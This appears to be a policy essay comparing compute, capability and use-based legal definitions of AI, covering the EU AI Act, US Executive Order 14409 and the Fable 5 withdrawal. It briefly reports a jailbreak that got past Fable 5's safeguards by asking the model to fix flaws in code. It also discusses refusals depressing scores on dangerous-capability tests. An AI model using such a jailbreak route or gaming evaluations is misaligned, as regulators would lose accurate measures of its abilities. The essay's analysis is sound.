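Compute is attractive mainly because a developer knows the figure in advance. Nobody can test what a model can do before it exists, but a company has to reserve its chips and plan the run months ahead. A rule based on compute can therefore apply while there is still time to prepare.

A compute threshold also limits the rule to a few companies. Large training runs cost millions of dollars and usually need specialised chips, so a high threshold leaves out university groups, small firms and hobbyists without naming them. At the end of 2024, only about two dozen published models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP.

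Most importantly, compute correlates with capability. A language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as developers increase its parameters, data and training compute together. Developers use these regularities, called scaling laws, to forecast how well a model will predict text before they train it. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Versions of GPT-3 trained with less than about 2 × 10²² FLOP could hardly do arithmetic, and the ability appeared fairly suddenly around that level.

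Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, in which a model that gets most digits of a sum right still scores zero. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that this scoring is often right, because a nearly correct sum is still wrong. If abilities can appear without warning, that is a reason to look closely at the largest models even when nobody can predict what they will be able to do.

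A compute threshold meets two of Schuett's six requirements, since it is precise and understandable. It is practicable for developers, who have the records, but not for outsiders. Whether it is over-inclusive, under-inclusive or flexible depends on what compute is used as a proxy for.

### What the number stands for

Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for at least three properties: a model's rank among the models of its time, its ability to do particular dangerous things (such as helping someone make a weapon), and its developer's wealth, since only a rich company can pay for the training run. In 2023 a single number could serve for all three, because the same few models were the most capable, the most worrying and the most expensive. That overlap has shrunk since.

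The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to five-fold a year, so a fixed threshold soon includes models that are no longer among the best. Better training methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that these improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute about every nine months. If that rate has held in the thirty months since the AI Act became law in mid-2024, the improvements amount to just over three doublings, or a factor of about ten. A model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP then would need about 10²⁴ now.

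Over time, a fixed compute threshold covers too many models to single out the leading ones, and it misses more of the models that have a given ability. A regulator that wants to watch only the leading models should therefore raise the threshold, while one worried about a particular ability, such as designing toxins, should lower it.

By 2025, training compute was already only loosely linked to rank. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested, named eight noteworthy frontier models of March 2025. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Turbo S are missing from Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, though some may be among the models that Epoch AI could not place with confidence. A rule set at 10²⁵ FLOP might therefore have missed half of the models that experts advising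 a government regarded as the frontier.

The correlation between training compute and capability is hard to measure from public information. Epoch AI rates its compute estimate as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models on its list. When a developer published too little, Epoch often estimated the compute from the model's test scores, so using those estimates to show that compute predicts test scores would be circular.

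Epoch AI also checked the method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. This is fairly good evidence that the relationship held among language models of similar age and efficiency. Epoch AI did not use the method for "reasoning" models, which do a lot of computing before they answer, because the relationship may differ for them.

The list also shows why compute alone defines a poor category for research. Three of the 33 models generate video. A study of how "models above 10²⁵ FLOP" affect office work would group a video generator with a programming assistant.

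### How many models cross the line

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how many models a fixed threshold will cover. Kumar and Manning projected that the computing power used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 40% of it, and later 30%, would go into training models that companies release. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with varied assumptions. The table gives the middle forecast, with the range that contained 90% of the results in brackets.

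| Year | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two columns are running totals, and they grow by more each year. The last column counts only new releases and hardly changes, because the threshold rises with the largest training run.

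Kumar and Manning found that the true counts for 2020 to 2023 fell within their method's ranges, which they call considerable evidence for the forecast. The evidence is weaker than that because they had fitted the method to data from those same years. Epoch AI's more recent list is a better check. Its newest models date from about the middle of 2025, and it has 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be. Kumar and Manning's middle forecast for that date is about 34. The current number is certainly higher, but it is unclear by how much. Epoch AI separately projects more than 200 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030.

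The number of models the AI Act will regulate could be lower or higher than these figures. It could be lower because some of the models will never go on sale in Europe and some may not be general-purpose. It could be higher because the source data cover only notable models, so the forecast probably misses some, and because companies that modify an existing model can acquire duties of their own.

A relative threshold covers a steady number of models, which would suit a regulator with a fixed staff. Kumar and Manning add that its merits depend on whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being ahead of other models. Both kinds of risk exist. Dangerous abilities do not disappear as better models arrive, but new and unexpected ones are most likely to appear in the largest models, and a relative threshold is better for finding those.

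### Computation at the time of use

Training happens before release, but a model also computes each time it answers, which is called inference. Early chatbots used very little compute per answer. Reasoning models first work through a problem at length, and they tend to do better the longer they work. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, describes how OpenAI's o1 improved on a hard mathematics test both with more training and with more time to compute on each question.

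Ord cites an estimate that using ten times more compute to run a model can improve performance about as much as using three to ten times more to train it. The gains often level off after a few more tenfold increases, and they are largest on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics.

One model can have several levels of ability, because its performance depends on how much computation the user pays for when running it, while its parameters and training compute stay the same. A threshold on training compute classifies the model the same way at every setting. For researchers, this is another hidden version of treatment, since two offices that bought the same model may have paid for quite different amounts of computation.

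Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the European threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging rules, and found that none imposes any duty based on the computation a model uses when it runs. Ansari also says that software around a model, such as tools and a memory, can turn a modest model into a capable agent. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while the underlying computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power supported nearly 1.8 times as much work by agents as a year before.

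Ansari concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. That is true if "determines" means that nothing else matters, but the case for thresholds needs only a reasonable correlation. The assurance that a model below the threshold is harmless has weakened most.

Some inference happens during training, and the rules handle that better. A developer may run one model many times and train the next on the results, or use a lot of compute on practice problems after pre-training. Ord notes that xAI reportedly used about as much compute on this later stage of Grok 4's training as on pre-training. Before the Commission issued its guidelines, Caputo worried that lawyers would have to stretch the Act's phrase about cumulative compute to cover such methods. The guidelines now expressly include most of this compute, at least where it changes the model's parameters or produces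 private training data.

### Filters, updates and the size of the developer

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these criticisms but reply that compute should only determine which models get a closer look. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls compute a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues describe thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary", and Ansari would also keep them as a first screen.

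The reply works well for models that a threshold wrongly includes, since the developer can ask for an exemption. It works less well for models that the threshold wrongly leaves out, because a filter gives nobody a reason to examine them. The AI Act lets the Commission designate such models on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. SB 53 has no such procedure, so in California the compute count alone determines whether a model is covered.

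Lawmakers can also let regulators update the figure without reopening the whole law. The AI Act allows the Commission to change the threshold, or add other indicators, by a delegated act, which is a rule the Commission adopts under powers the legislators gave it. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to be able to replace compute as the measure, as well as change the threshold, and they mention the number of users as an alternative.

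An easy procedure for changing the threshold does not settle whether to raise or lower it. The Act's definition refers to the most advanced models, and the Commission says this level is not fixed, which suggests raising the threshold as models grow. But a higher threshold would also drop older models whose risks to public health and security have not changed. Legislators would have to choose between tracking the most advanced models and continuing to cover older models that still pose risks before a delegated act could serve either aim well.

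A third reply is to add a test of the developer's size, as California and New York have done. Regulators can check revenue in a company's accounts without technical knowledge, and a revenue test does not go out of date when training methods improve. It also keeps heavy duties off small companies as more of them can afford 10²⁶ operations.

Revenue mainly measures whether a company can afford to comply with a rule. A new company with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could train one of the world's most powerful models and still have less than $500 million in revenue. In California, it would still have to issue transparency and incident reports, but it would not have to publish a safety framework.

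A better argument for looking at the developer comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that independent auditors examine whole companies instead of single models. Harm can come from a model that a company uses only internally, from stolen files or from bad decisions by managers, and a count of operations does not measure any of these risks. The paper defines frontier AI without mentioning compute, as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best. This avoids the problem that a fixed compute threshold changes in meaning over time, but it requires someone to measure performance.

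### The seven test cases

| Test case | Training compute | General-purpose under the 10²³ criterion | Presumed systemic risk at 10²⁵ | Covered by SB 53 at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing formula | none | no | no | no |
| Credit score | about 10⁹ FLOP | no | no | no |
| Chess program | none | no | no | no |
| Protein-design model | modest | no | no | no |
| Frontier language model | above 10²⁵ FLOP | yes | yes | yes, if above 10²⁶ |
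| Small model trained on its outputs | far below the large model's | if above 10²³ | no | no |
| Hiring product | that of the model inside | the model, not the product | the model, not the product | the model, not the product |

A training-compute threshold singles out the frontier language model, which no definition by technique could do. It also excludes the chess program, for a sensible reason. It excludes the housing formula and the credit score too, which is right for a law about catastrophic risk but would not help a legislator who wanted to protect applicants.

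The hiring product contains a model above the compute threshold, so the model's developer has duties and the software firm generally does not. Slaughter and May, a law firm, explains that a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Connecting a model to a page that ranks applicants takes no training.

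The European rules would not cover the protein-design model because it uses too little compute. Even with far more compute, it would fall outside them because it neither produces language nor performs a wide range of tasks. Epoch AI looked for biology models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and found none that any developer had disclosed. The 2023 US executive order addressed this by setting a threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data that was a thousand times lower than its general one. A compute threshold seems to work better when lawmakers say which risk it is for and choose the number to match.

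A small model trained on a large model's outputs is the most awkward case. Under the European Commission's rules, its compute total includes the compute used to generate the private answers it learned from, but not the compute used to train the large model. This makes some sense, since the small model may learn only part of what the large one can do. New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, expressly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the training cost more than $5 million. In Europe, the Commission can still designate the small model as having systemic risk, but it would first need evidence of what the model can do.

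## Definitions by capability

A definition by capability classifies models by what they can do, so it needs no proxy. A legislator worried about hacking can write a rule for models that are able to break into computers, whatever their architecture and however little compute their developers used. A model counts as able to do something if a competent person who tries can get the model to do it, even if its users normally don't ask for it. The United States adopted a definition of this kind in June 2026, but the government has kept the threshold secret.

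### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order is about "covered frontier models" but does not define them. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, points this out in its *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the programme's secrecy. The president left the definition to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the agency that protects civilian government networks. They had 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and they also had to set the threshold at which a model is covered. They share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

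The director of the NSA makes the final decision after consulting other officials, but the wording leaves unclear what that decision covers. "Such a determination" most naturally means the choice of threshold, but Senator Budd's office (2026) read the passage as a power to decide when to share the test results. Under either reading, the text doesn't specify who decides that a particular model has crossed the threshold.

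The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

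Another clause provides that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. In the week of the signing, an essay in the online law journal Just Security praised the benchmark as something a mandatory system would need, but regretted that the administration had not made the review binding.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government acted against two models ten days after the signing, seven weeks before the deadline for setting a threshold. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, they share an underlying model. Fable 5 has more safeguards and was for everyone, while Mythos 5 was for a selected group of users.

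On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny access to both models to every foreign national inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had switched the models off for all its customers. According to Protect Democracy, the department had given the company ninety minutes to comply.

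The department's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read particular code and fix any flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* traced the order to a 2018 export control law. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that certain exports need a licence, and the department had done so fairly regularly for chip sales to China. Bloomberg published the letter four days later, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog confirms that the order was such a notice. The essay calls it an open question whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers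 a foreigner's prompt. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

Commerce's letter names two products but does not state which attribute put them on the list. In Sartori's terms, it has an extension but no intension. Another company could not have worked out from the letter whether its own model would be next. Anthropic's reply also raised a question that any definition by capability has to answer, whether a model is dangerous because it can do a certain thing or because it can do more than the models already on the market. Under the first standard, officials would have had to withdraw GPT-5.5 as well, if Anthropic was right about that model.

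In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Anthropic had promised to let federal authorities test its models before release. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

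### Whether this is licensing

Several commentators think the government has created a licensing system despite the clause against one. In *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls it a "de facto" system and says it is still an open question which models it covers. Conner had made the case more fully in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that no single step amounts to licensing but the steps together do, because the government now sets the standards, chooses who gets a model early and decides when the public gets it.

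The main evidence besides the Anthropic episode is OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It launched the model broadly after the administration gave its approval in early July. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the other side of American politics, had already reached the same conclusion as Conner in June, in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

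The export letter rested on a different law and OpenAI agreed to the delay, as defenders of the order can point out. These facts do not help their case much, because OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its best products overnight and was not in a good position to refuse. For two and a half weeks Anthropic's models were subject to a licence requirement, and the terms on which Commerce lifted it resemble a licence with conditions. The present arrangement lacks a published rule on who needs a licence, criteria for granting one and a way to appeal, but these parts of an ordinary licensing law mostly protect the applicant.

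### A threshold that few people may see

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete, but would not release it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) learned from people whom officials had briefed that it defines a covered frontier model by three attributes:

covered = closed-source ∩ state of the art ∩ national security risk

The same people said that the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". A developer could therefore check only whether a model is "closed-source", meaning that the company does not release the model's parameters. That describes how a company distributes a model and has no bearing on what the model can do.

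The framework also leaves out open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many of these are capable, including advanced Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), replies that a scheme for cooperating with developers was never the right tool for Chinese models. That is fair, but the exemption also covers American open models. Testing before release matters most for open models, because a developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall parameters that thousands of people have downloaded. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies they might include open models later. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that some companies that work with open models worry about being left out, because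 customers may prefer products that seem to have the government's approval.

Protect Democracy asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of them. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", and 28 identify trusted partners for a covered model. The government withheld the framework partly on national security grounds. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who, when reporters asked about the framework in August, said that "just because things are unclassified" the White House would not "broadcast them to everyone".

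An unpublished threshold may not be a definition at all for the people it affects, because a definition should let someone classify a new case without asking whoever wrote it. The NSA's threshold may let the NSA do this very well. A company inside the process can get an answer about each model but cannot predict the answer for the next one. A company outside the process has only the phrase "covered frontier model". For everyone except a few officials and the developers they tell, the threshold fails Schuett's requirements that a legal definition be precise, understandable and practicable.

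The events of June make it hard to accept the reply that the framework is voluntary, and so binds nobody and needs no definition that outsiders can apply. A better reply is that publishing the benchmark would let developers train their models to pass it, and would show attackers which abilities worry the government. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Mitchell quotes, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees none for hiding how the programme works. Protect Democracy does not ask for the classified thresholds either.

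The argument for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. Examination boards keep their questions secret but publish the syllabus and the pass mark. The government could similarly keep its test questions secret but announce that it covers any model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human help. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), senators ask for something close to this, a public statutory framework on a sound technical basis.

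Secrecy also prevents researchers outside the government from comparing covered models with others, because they do not know which models are covered. They cannot, for example, study whether early access by trusted partners reduces break-ins.

### High-impact capabilities in Europe

The European AI Act has a published definition by capability, the "high-impact capabilities" for which its compute threshold is only a presumption. When the Commission designates a model itself, it uses seven criteria in an annex:

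- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use;
- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the Union;
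- the number of registered end users.

Only the benchmarks measure capability directly. The first three criteria describe what went into the model, and the last two describe how widely people use it. An official who relied mainly on the number of users could designate a popular model that is no more capable than its competitors. The Act allows this because a model's impact can count as well as its capabilities, but "high-impact capabilities" would then be a poor description of why the model is on the list.

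The European definition is relative, like the term "frontier". A threshold for hacking ability can be absolute and, like a fixed compute threshold, cover more models every year. If every new model can find software flaws as well as Fable 5 could, a rule written for two models will soon cover most of the market.

Capability could also determine which models count as general-purpose in the first place, for which the Commission currently uses compute. Burden and colleagues (2025) proposed a framework of this kind. Any such framework has to settle on a list of abilities, a pass mark for each, and the number of passes that makes a model general. If sᵢ is a model's score on ability i and tᵢ is the pass mark, then a model is general-purpose when

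(number of abilities with sᵢ ≥ tᵢ) ≥ k.

Burden and colleagues' idea resembles Collier and Mahon's family resemblance in that neither requires any single ability. It avoids the weakness of the word "AI", whose seven test cases shared so little. If a model must have at least k of n listed abilities to count as general-purpose, any two general-purpose models share at least 2k − n of them. With six abilities listed and four required, they share at least two. A legislator who wants the models to be more alike can raise k. Choosing the abilities to list is harder, since the Commission gave up on naming the tasks that make a model general.

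### General intelligence and superintelligence

Some lawmakers want to regulate systems that may not exist yet, and for these a definition by capability is almost the only option. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, matches or exceeds human performance across most domains or tasks, and has the potential to change itself in ways that could escape human control. The definition also covers systems that could easily be modified to have all three attributes.

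The second attribute leaves much open, because "most" tasks means more than half of some list, and the bill contains no list. A model that matches people at nine out of ten kinds of office work and none out of ten kinds of manual work matches them at 45% of the tasks. If the list has only three kinds of manual work, the figure is 69%, and the same model meets the requirement. The word "match" is also odd in a definition of superintelligence, because researchers usually call a system that is as good as people at most things artificial general intelligence. In Sartori's terms, the senators gave the attributes of a higher concept the name of a lower, more demanding one.

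The senators applied the bill's main duties to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, rather than relying on this definition of superintelligence. The bill uses the term mainly to describe something the Department of Energy should prepare for. This is a sensible use of a vague term, because officials can plan for superintelligence without defining it exactly, while a company facing a daily fine needs to know whether the bill covers it.

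Private contracts have had the same problem. The Information reported in December 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to treat general intelligence as achieved once OpenAI's systems could earn at least $100 billion in profits. An accountant can check that threshold, but a very profitable advertising tool would meet it, while a highly capable system given away for free would not. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would verify any claim by OpenAI to have achieved general intelligence. Both this agreement and the executive order leave the decision to designated people because nobody has written a test that others could apply.

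### The case for measuring ability

The main advantage of a definition by capability is that it is based on the property that makes a model dangerous. A toxin is just as harmful if the model used to design it took little compute to train. Unlike a compute threshold, a capability threshold does not go out of date when training methods improve. It also covers models that learned their skills from another model's answers, and models that become capable only when they run for hours, provided that testers run them for that long.

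Developers can also see from a capability definition what the rule is for. If a rule covers models that can hack, a developer can avoid it by removing that ability, which makes the public safer. A developer can avoid a compute threshold by training with slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the model may be just as dangerous. Capability definitions are starting to appear in legislation as well as orders. According to *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Representative Nate Moran's bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, uses a capability threshold to decide which models it covers. The post calls this method "tricky but in theory great".

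### Problems of measurement

Schuett rated definitions by capability highly for precision and practicability. Those ratings fit abilities that anyone can observe, such as moving a robot arm, much better than they fit hacking, which someone has to measure.

A capability rule cannot apply while a company is still planning a training run, because testers need a trained model. OpenAI had not yet released the models that broke into Hugging Face, and Mitchell cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July 2026. The order's 30-day window opens only shortly before release, and officials have reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing at that stage gives the best picture of what the public will get, though it is least likely to catch a model that is dangerous to its own developer. Companies can test half-trained models, but those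 tests will miss abilities that appear late in training.

**Models outgrow the tests.** METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would take. In March 2025, METR found that this length was about an hour for the best model and had been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, if a test's longest tasks are four times as long as the best model can manage, models would outgrow the test in about fourteen months, or sooner if progress sped up.

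Tests that have become too easy are a bigger problem for the European definition than for the American one. The European term "high-impact capabilities" depends on knowing which model is the most advanced, and a test can't show that once every leading model solves nearly every task in it. An absolute threshold, like the American one, still works because a model that solves every task has certainly crossed it. A regulator who later wants a higher threshold will still need new tests.

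**Scores vary by chance.** Suppose a law covers any model that solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. A model that solves such tasks 47% of the time will reach 50 in about three tests out of ten. If the developer may choose which result to submit, the model will probably avoid the threshold. If the government tests it ten times, it will almost certainly reach the threshold at least once. The rule therefore has to specify the number of attempts, as well as the tasks and the pass mark.

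A model's score can change with the wording of its instructions. Suppose testers give one model the same coding tasks twice. It completes 16% of them when the testers describe the work as research on making AI more capable, but 10% when they describe it as research on making AI safe.

If the pass mark were 13%, the same model would be covered or not depending on how the testers described the work. Tests of dangerous abilities are especially affected because developers train models to refuse many of the tasks the regulator most wants to test. A model may score low on a hacking test because it cannot break into a system, or because it can but did not try.

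The usual remedy is to try many ways of running the test and keep the best result:

capability = the highest score over all ways of running the model

A model's score on a test depends on the prompts, tools and amount of computation that testers use. Testers can try only some combinations, so they may underestimate the best result the model can achieve, but they will not overestimate it unless luck or leaked answers inflate the score. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model has an ability, while a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks one.

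The formula also helps to explain the dispute over Fable 5. If jailbreaks count among the ways of running a model, Fable 5 can do nearly everything Mythos 5 can, because the two share the same parameters and the safeguards make no difference to the definition. If jailbreaks do not count, Fable 5 is the less capable of the two. Anthropic argued that no company can probably achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks at present, that its safeguards made misuse expensive and easy to detect, and that treating one narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would stop new releases across the industry. This is a good argument about when to withdraw a product, but it does not settle what the model can do, and someone who steals the parameters can run the model without the safeguards.

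### The seven test cases

The order's column in the table is partly a guess, because the threshold is secret.

| Test case | Order 14409's cyber threshold | High-impact capabilities under the AI Act | Superintelligence in the Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing formula | no | no | no |
| Credit score | no | no | no |
| Chess program | no | no | no |
| Protein-design model | no, the tests are about hacking | no, it is not general-purpose | no |
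| Frontier language model | probably | yes | depends on the list of tasks |
| Small model trained on its outputs | if it learned enough; reportedly not if its parameters are public | if it matches the best models | no |
| Hiring product | the model, not the product | the model, not the product | no |

A definition by capability works best for small models that learn from larger ones. Compute thresholds miss these models because training them takes little compute, but a capability test would detect whatever skills they had learned.

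The protein-design model falls outside both rules for a different reason. It might help someone make a toxin, but the order's only test is for hacking, and the European definition applies only to general-purpose models. A capability rule covers only the dangers its drafters thought to test for, so a government worried about toxins needs a separate test in biology. By contrast, the chess program is better than any human at chess, but nobody needs protection from it.

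Capability is largely irrelevant for the hiring product, because a much weaker model could rank the applicants just as unfairly, and so could the housing office's spreadsheet.

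## Definitions by use

A definition by use classifies software by what people use it for. A rule for systems that rank job applicants covers the hiring product in the seventh test case no matter how old or capable its model is. The European AI Act's high-risk rules mostly work this way, as do New York City's law on hiring tools and a Colorado law on decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Under all three, the company that sells or uses a system usually has to decide what it is for.

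### How a system becomes high-risk in Europe

High-risk systems carry most of the AI Act's duties for AI systems, including risk management, checks on data, documentation and human oversight. The provider, meaning the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name, does the classifying, and national authorities can check the result. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the steps:

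1. The provider checks that the software is an AI system at all. If it is not, it cannot be high-risk.
2. The provider works out the intended purpose, which depends on what it has written in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.
3. The provider asks whether the system is a safety component of a product under certain European safety laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices, or is itself such a product. If so, and if that product must undergo assessment by an outside body, the system is high-risk.
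4. The provider also compares the purpose with a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. A system with a listed use is high-risk unless an exemption applies.
5. The provider may claim an exemption for a system with a listed use if the system only does a minor task.

In the notation of sets, let S be safety components and regulated products, T products that need outside assessment, U systems with a listed use, X systems that do a minor task and P systems that profile people. Then:

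high-risk = AI ∩ [(S ∩ T) ∪ (U ∩ (not X ∪ P))]

Four kinds of task count as minor: carrying out a narrow procedural step, improving work that a person has already finished, detecting departures from earlier patterns of decision without replacing human judgment, and preparing for a later assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate their work, finances, health or behaviour.

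The European Commission gives the example of software that writes job descriptions. If a recruiter supplies the tasks and qualifications, the software performs a narrow procedural task and is exempt. If the software chooses the qualifications itself and then judges applicants' CVs against them, it is high-risk. A provider cannot avoid this classification by splitting the work between several modules, because the Commission would assess them together. Adding a human reviewer does not exempt a system either, so a tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can override every ranking.

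Small differences in who uses a system, and for whom, can still change its class. A program that scores consumers' creditworthiness is on the list, but one that scores only companies is not, even when the owner personally guarantees the loan. When an accounting firm checks for money laundering because the law requires it to, the firm is acting for itself, so its software does not count as a law enforcement system.

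### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union amended these rules by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the European Parliament had approved by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The legislators thought the term "safety component" was unclear and might put too many products in the high-risk category.

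Under the original definition, a component counted if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure would endanger the health and safety of people or property. The amended definition keeps both criteria but specifies that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A new paragraph excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of things like convenience, efficiency and quality control, but the next paragraph brings back any whose failure would endanger health and safety.

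If F is the set of components with a safety function in the old, undefined sense, F* the set in the new sense, and M the set whose failure is dangerous, the change is

F ∪ M → F* ∪ M.

It removes only components that are in F but in neither F* nor M. Few components fit that description, since a part that matters for safety usually becomes dangerous when it fails. Two months earlier, the European Commission had read the old definition in much the same way, writing that a safety function must be intended to prevent or mitigate risks.

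Suppose a household gas boiler has four AI features. Gas appliances come under one of the listed safety laws and need outside assessment. The second and third features follow the Commission's examples, and the fourth is a harder variant of the third.

| Feature | Original test | Amended test |
|---|---|---|
| Detects an abnormal flame and shuts off the gas | safety component, by its purpose | the same |
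| Adjusts combustion to save gas, but a fault could produce carbon monoxide | safety component, because failure is dangerous | the same |
| Learns when the family is at home, and a fault means a cold evening or a higher bill | not a safety component | the same, now by an express exclusion |
| Turns the heating down in an empty holiday home, and a fault could let the pipes freeze and burst | probably a safety component, because failure damages property | disputed |

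The last row is disputed because the amended definition still includes property, but the paragraph that brings dangerous systems back mentions only "health and safety". A manufacturer could argue that the feature serves only convenience and that a burst pipe in an empty house endangers nobody. An authority could reply that preventing frost damage is not a "non-safety" matter. A court would have to settle the question, even though the amendment was meant to bring clarity.

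The new dates matter more for this boiler than the new wording. High-risk duties for systems in regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. For the listed uses, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once technical standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

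A manufacturer that lawfully sells a first unit before the new date can keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. If the boiler goes on sale in June 2028, its gas features will be classified as high-risk, but the duties may not apply to that model for years. Under the original timetable, they would have applied from the first sale.

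The legislators also moved machinery to a different part of the Act's annex. A camera system that stops an industrial robot when a person comes near can still be high-risk, but most of the Act's duties no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

### Who decides what a system is for

*The AI Omnibus* (2026), from the European digital rights group EDRi, objects that the amendments make the high-risk class depend too much on how providers describe their products. A company could present a tool that controls the pace of factory work as an optimiser. The objection is weaker than it looks for safety components, because whether their failure would be dangerous depends on what the product does. It is stronger for the listed uses, where the class depends on intended purpose and the provider assesses its own exemption.

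Providers must register exempted systems in a public database. The Commission had proposed abolishing this requirement, but the legislators kept it and shortened the entry. EDRi points out that the public record no longer has to give the provider's reasons or the countries where it sells the system. National authorities can still request the full assessment, and they can use the register to find out whom to ask. Journalists, researchers and rejected applicants cannot request it, so the public will see that a company has exempted a system but not why.

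### New York's hiring tools

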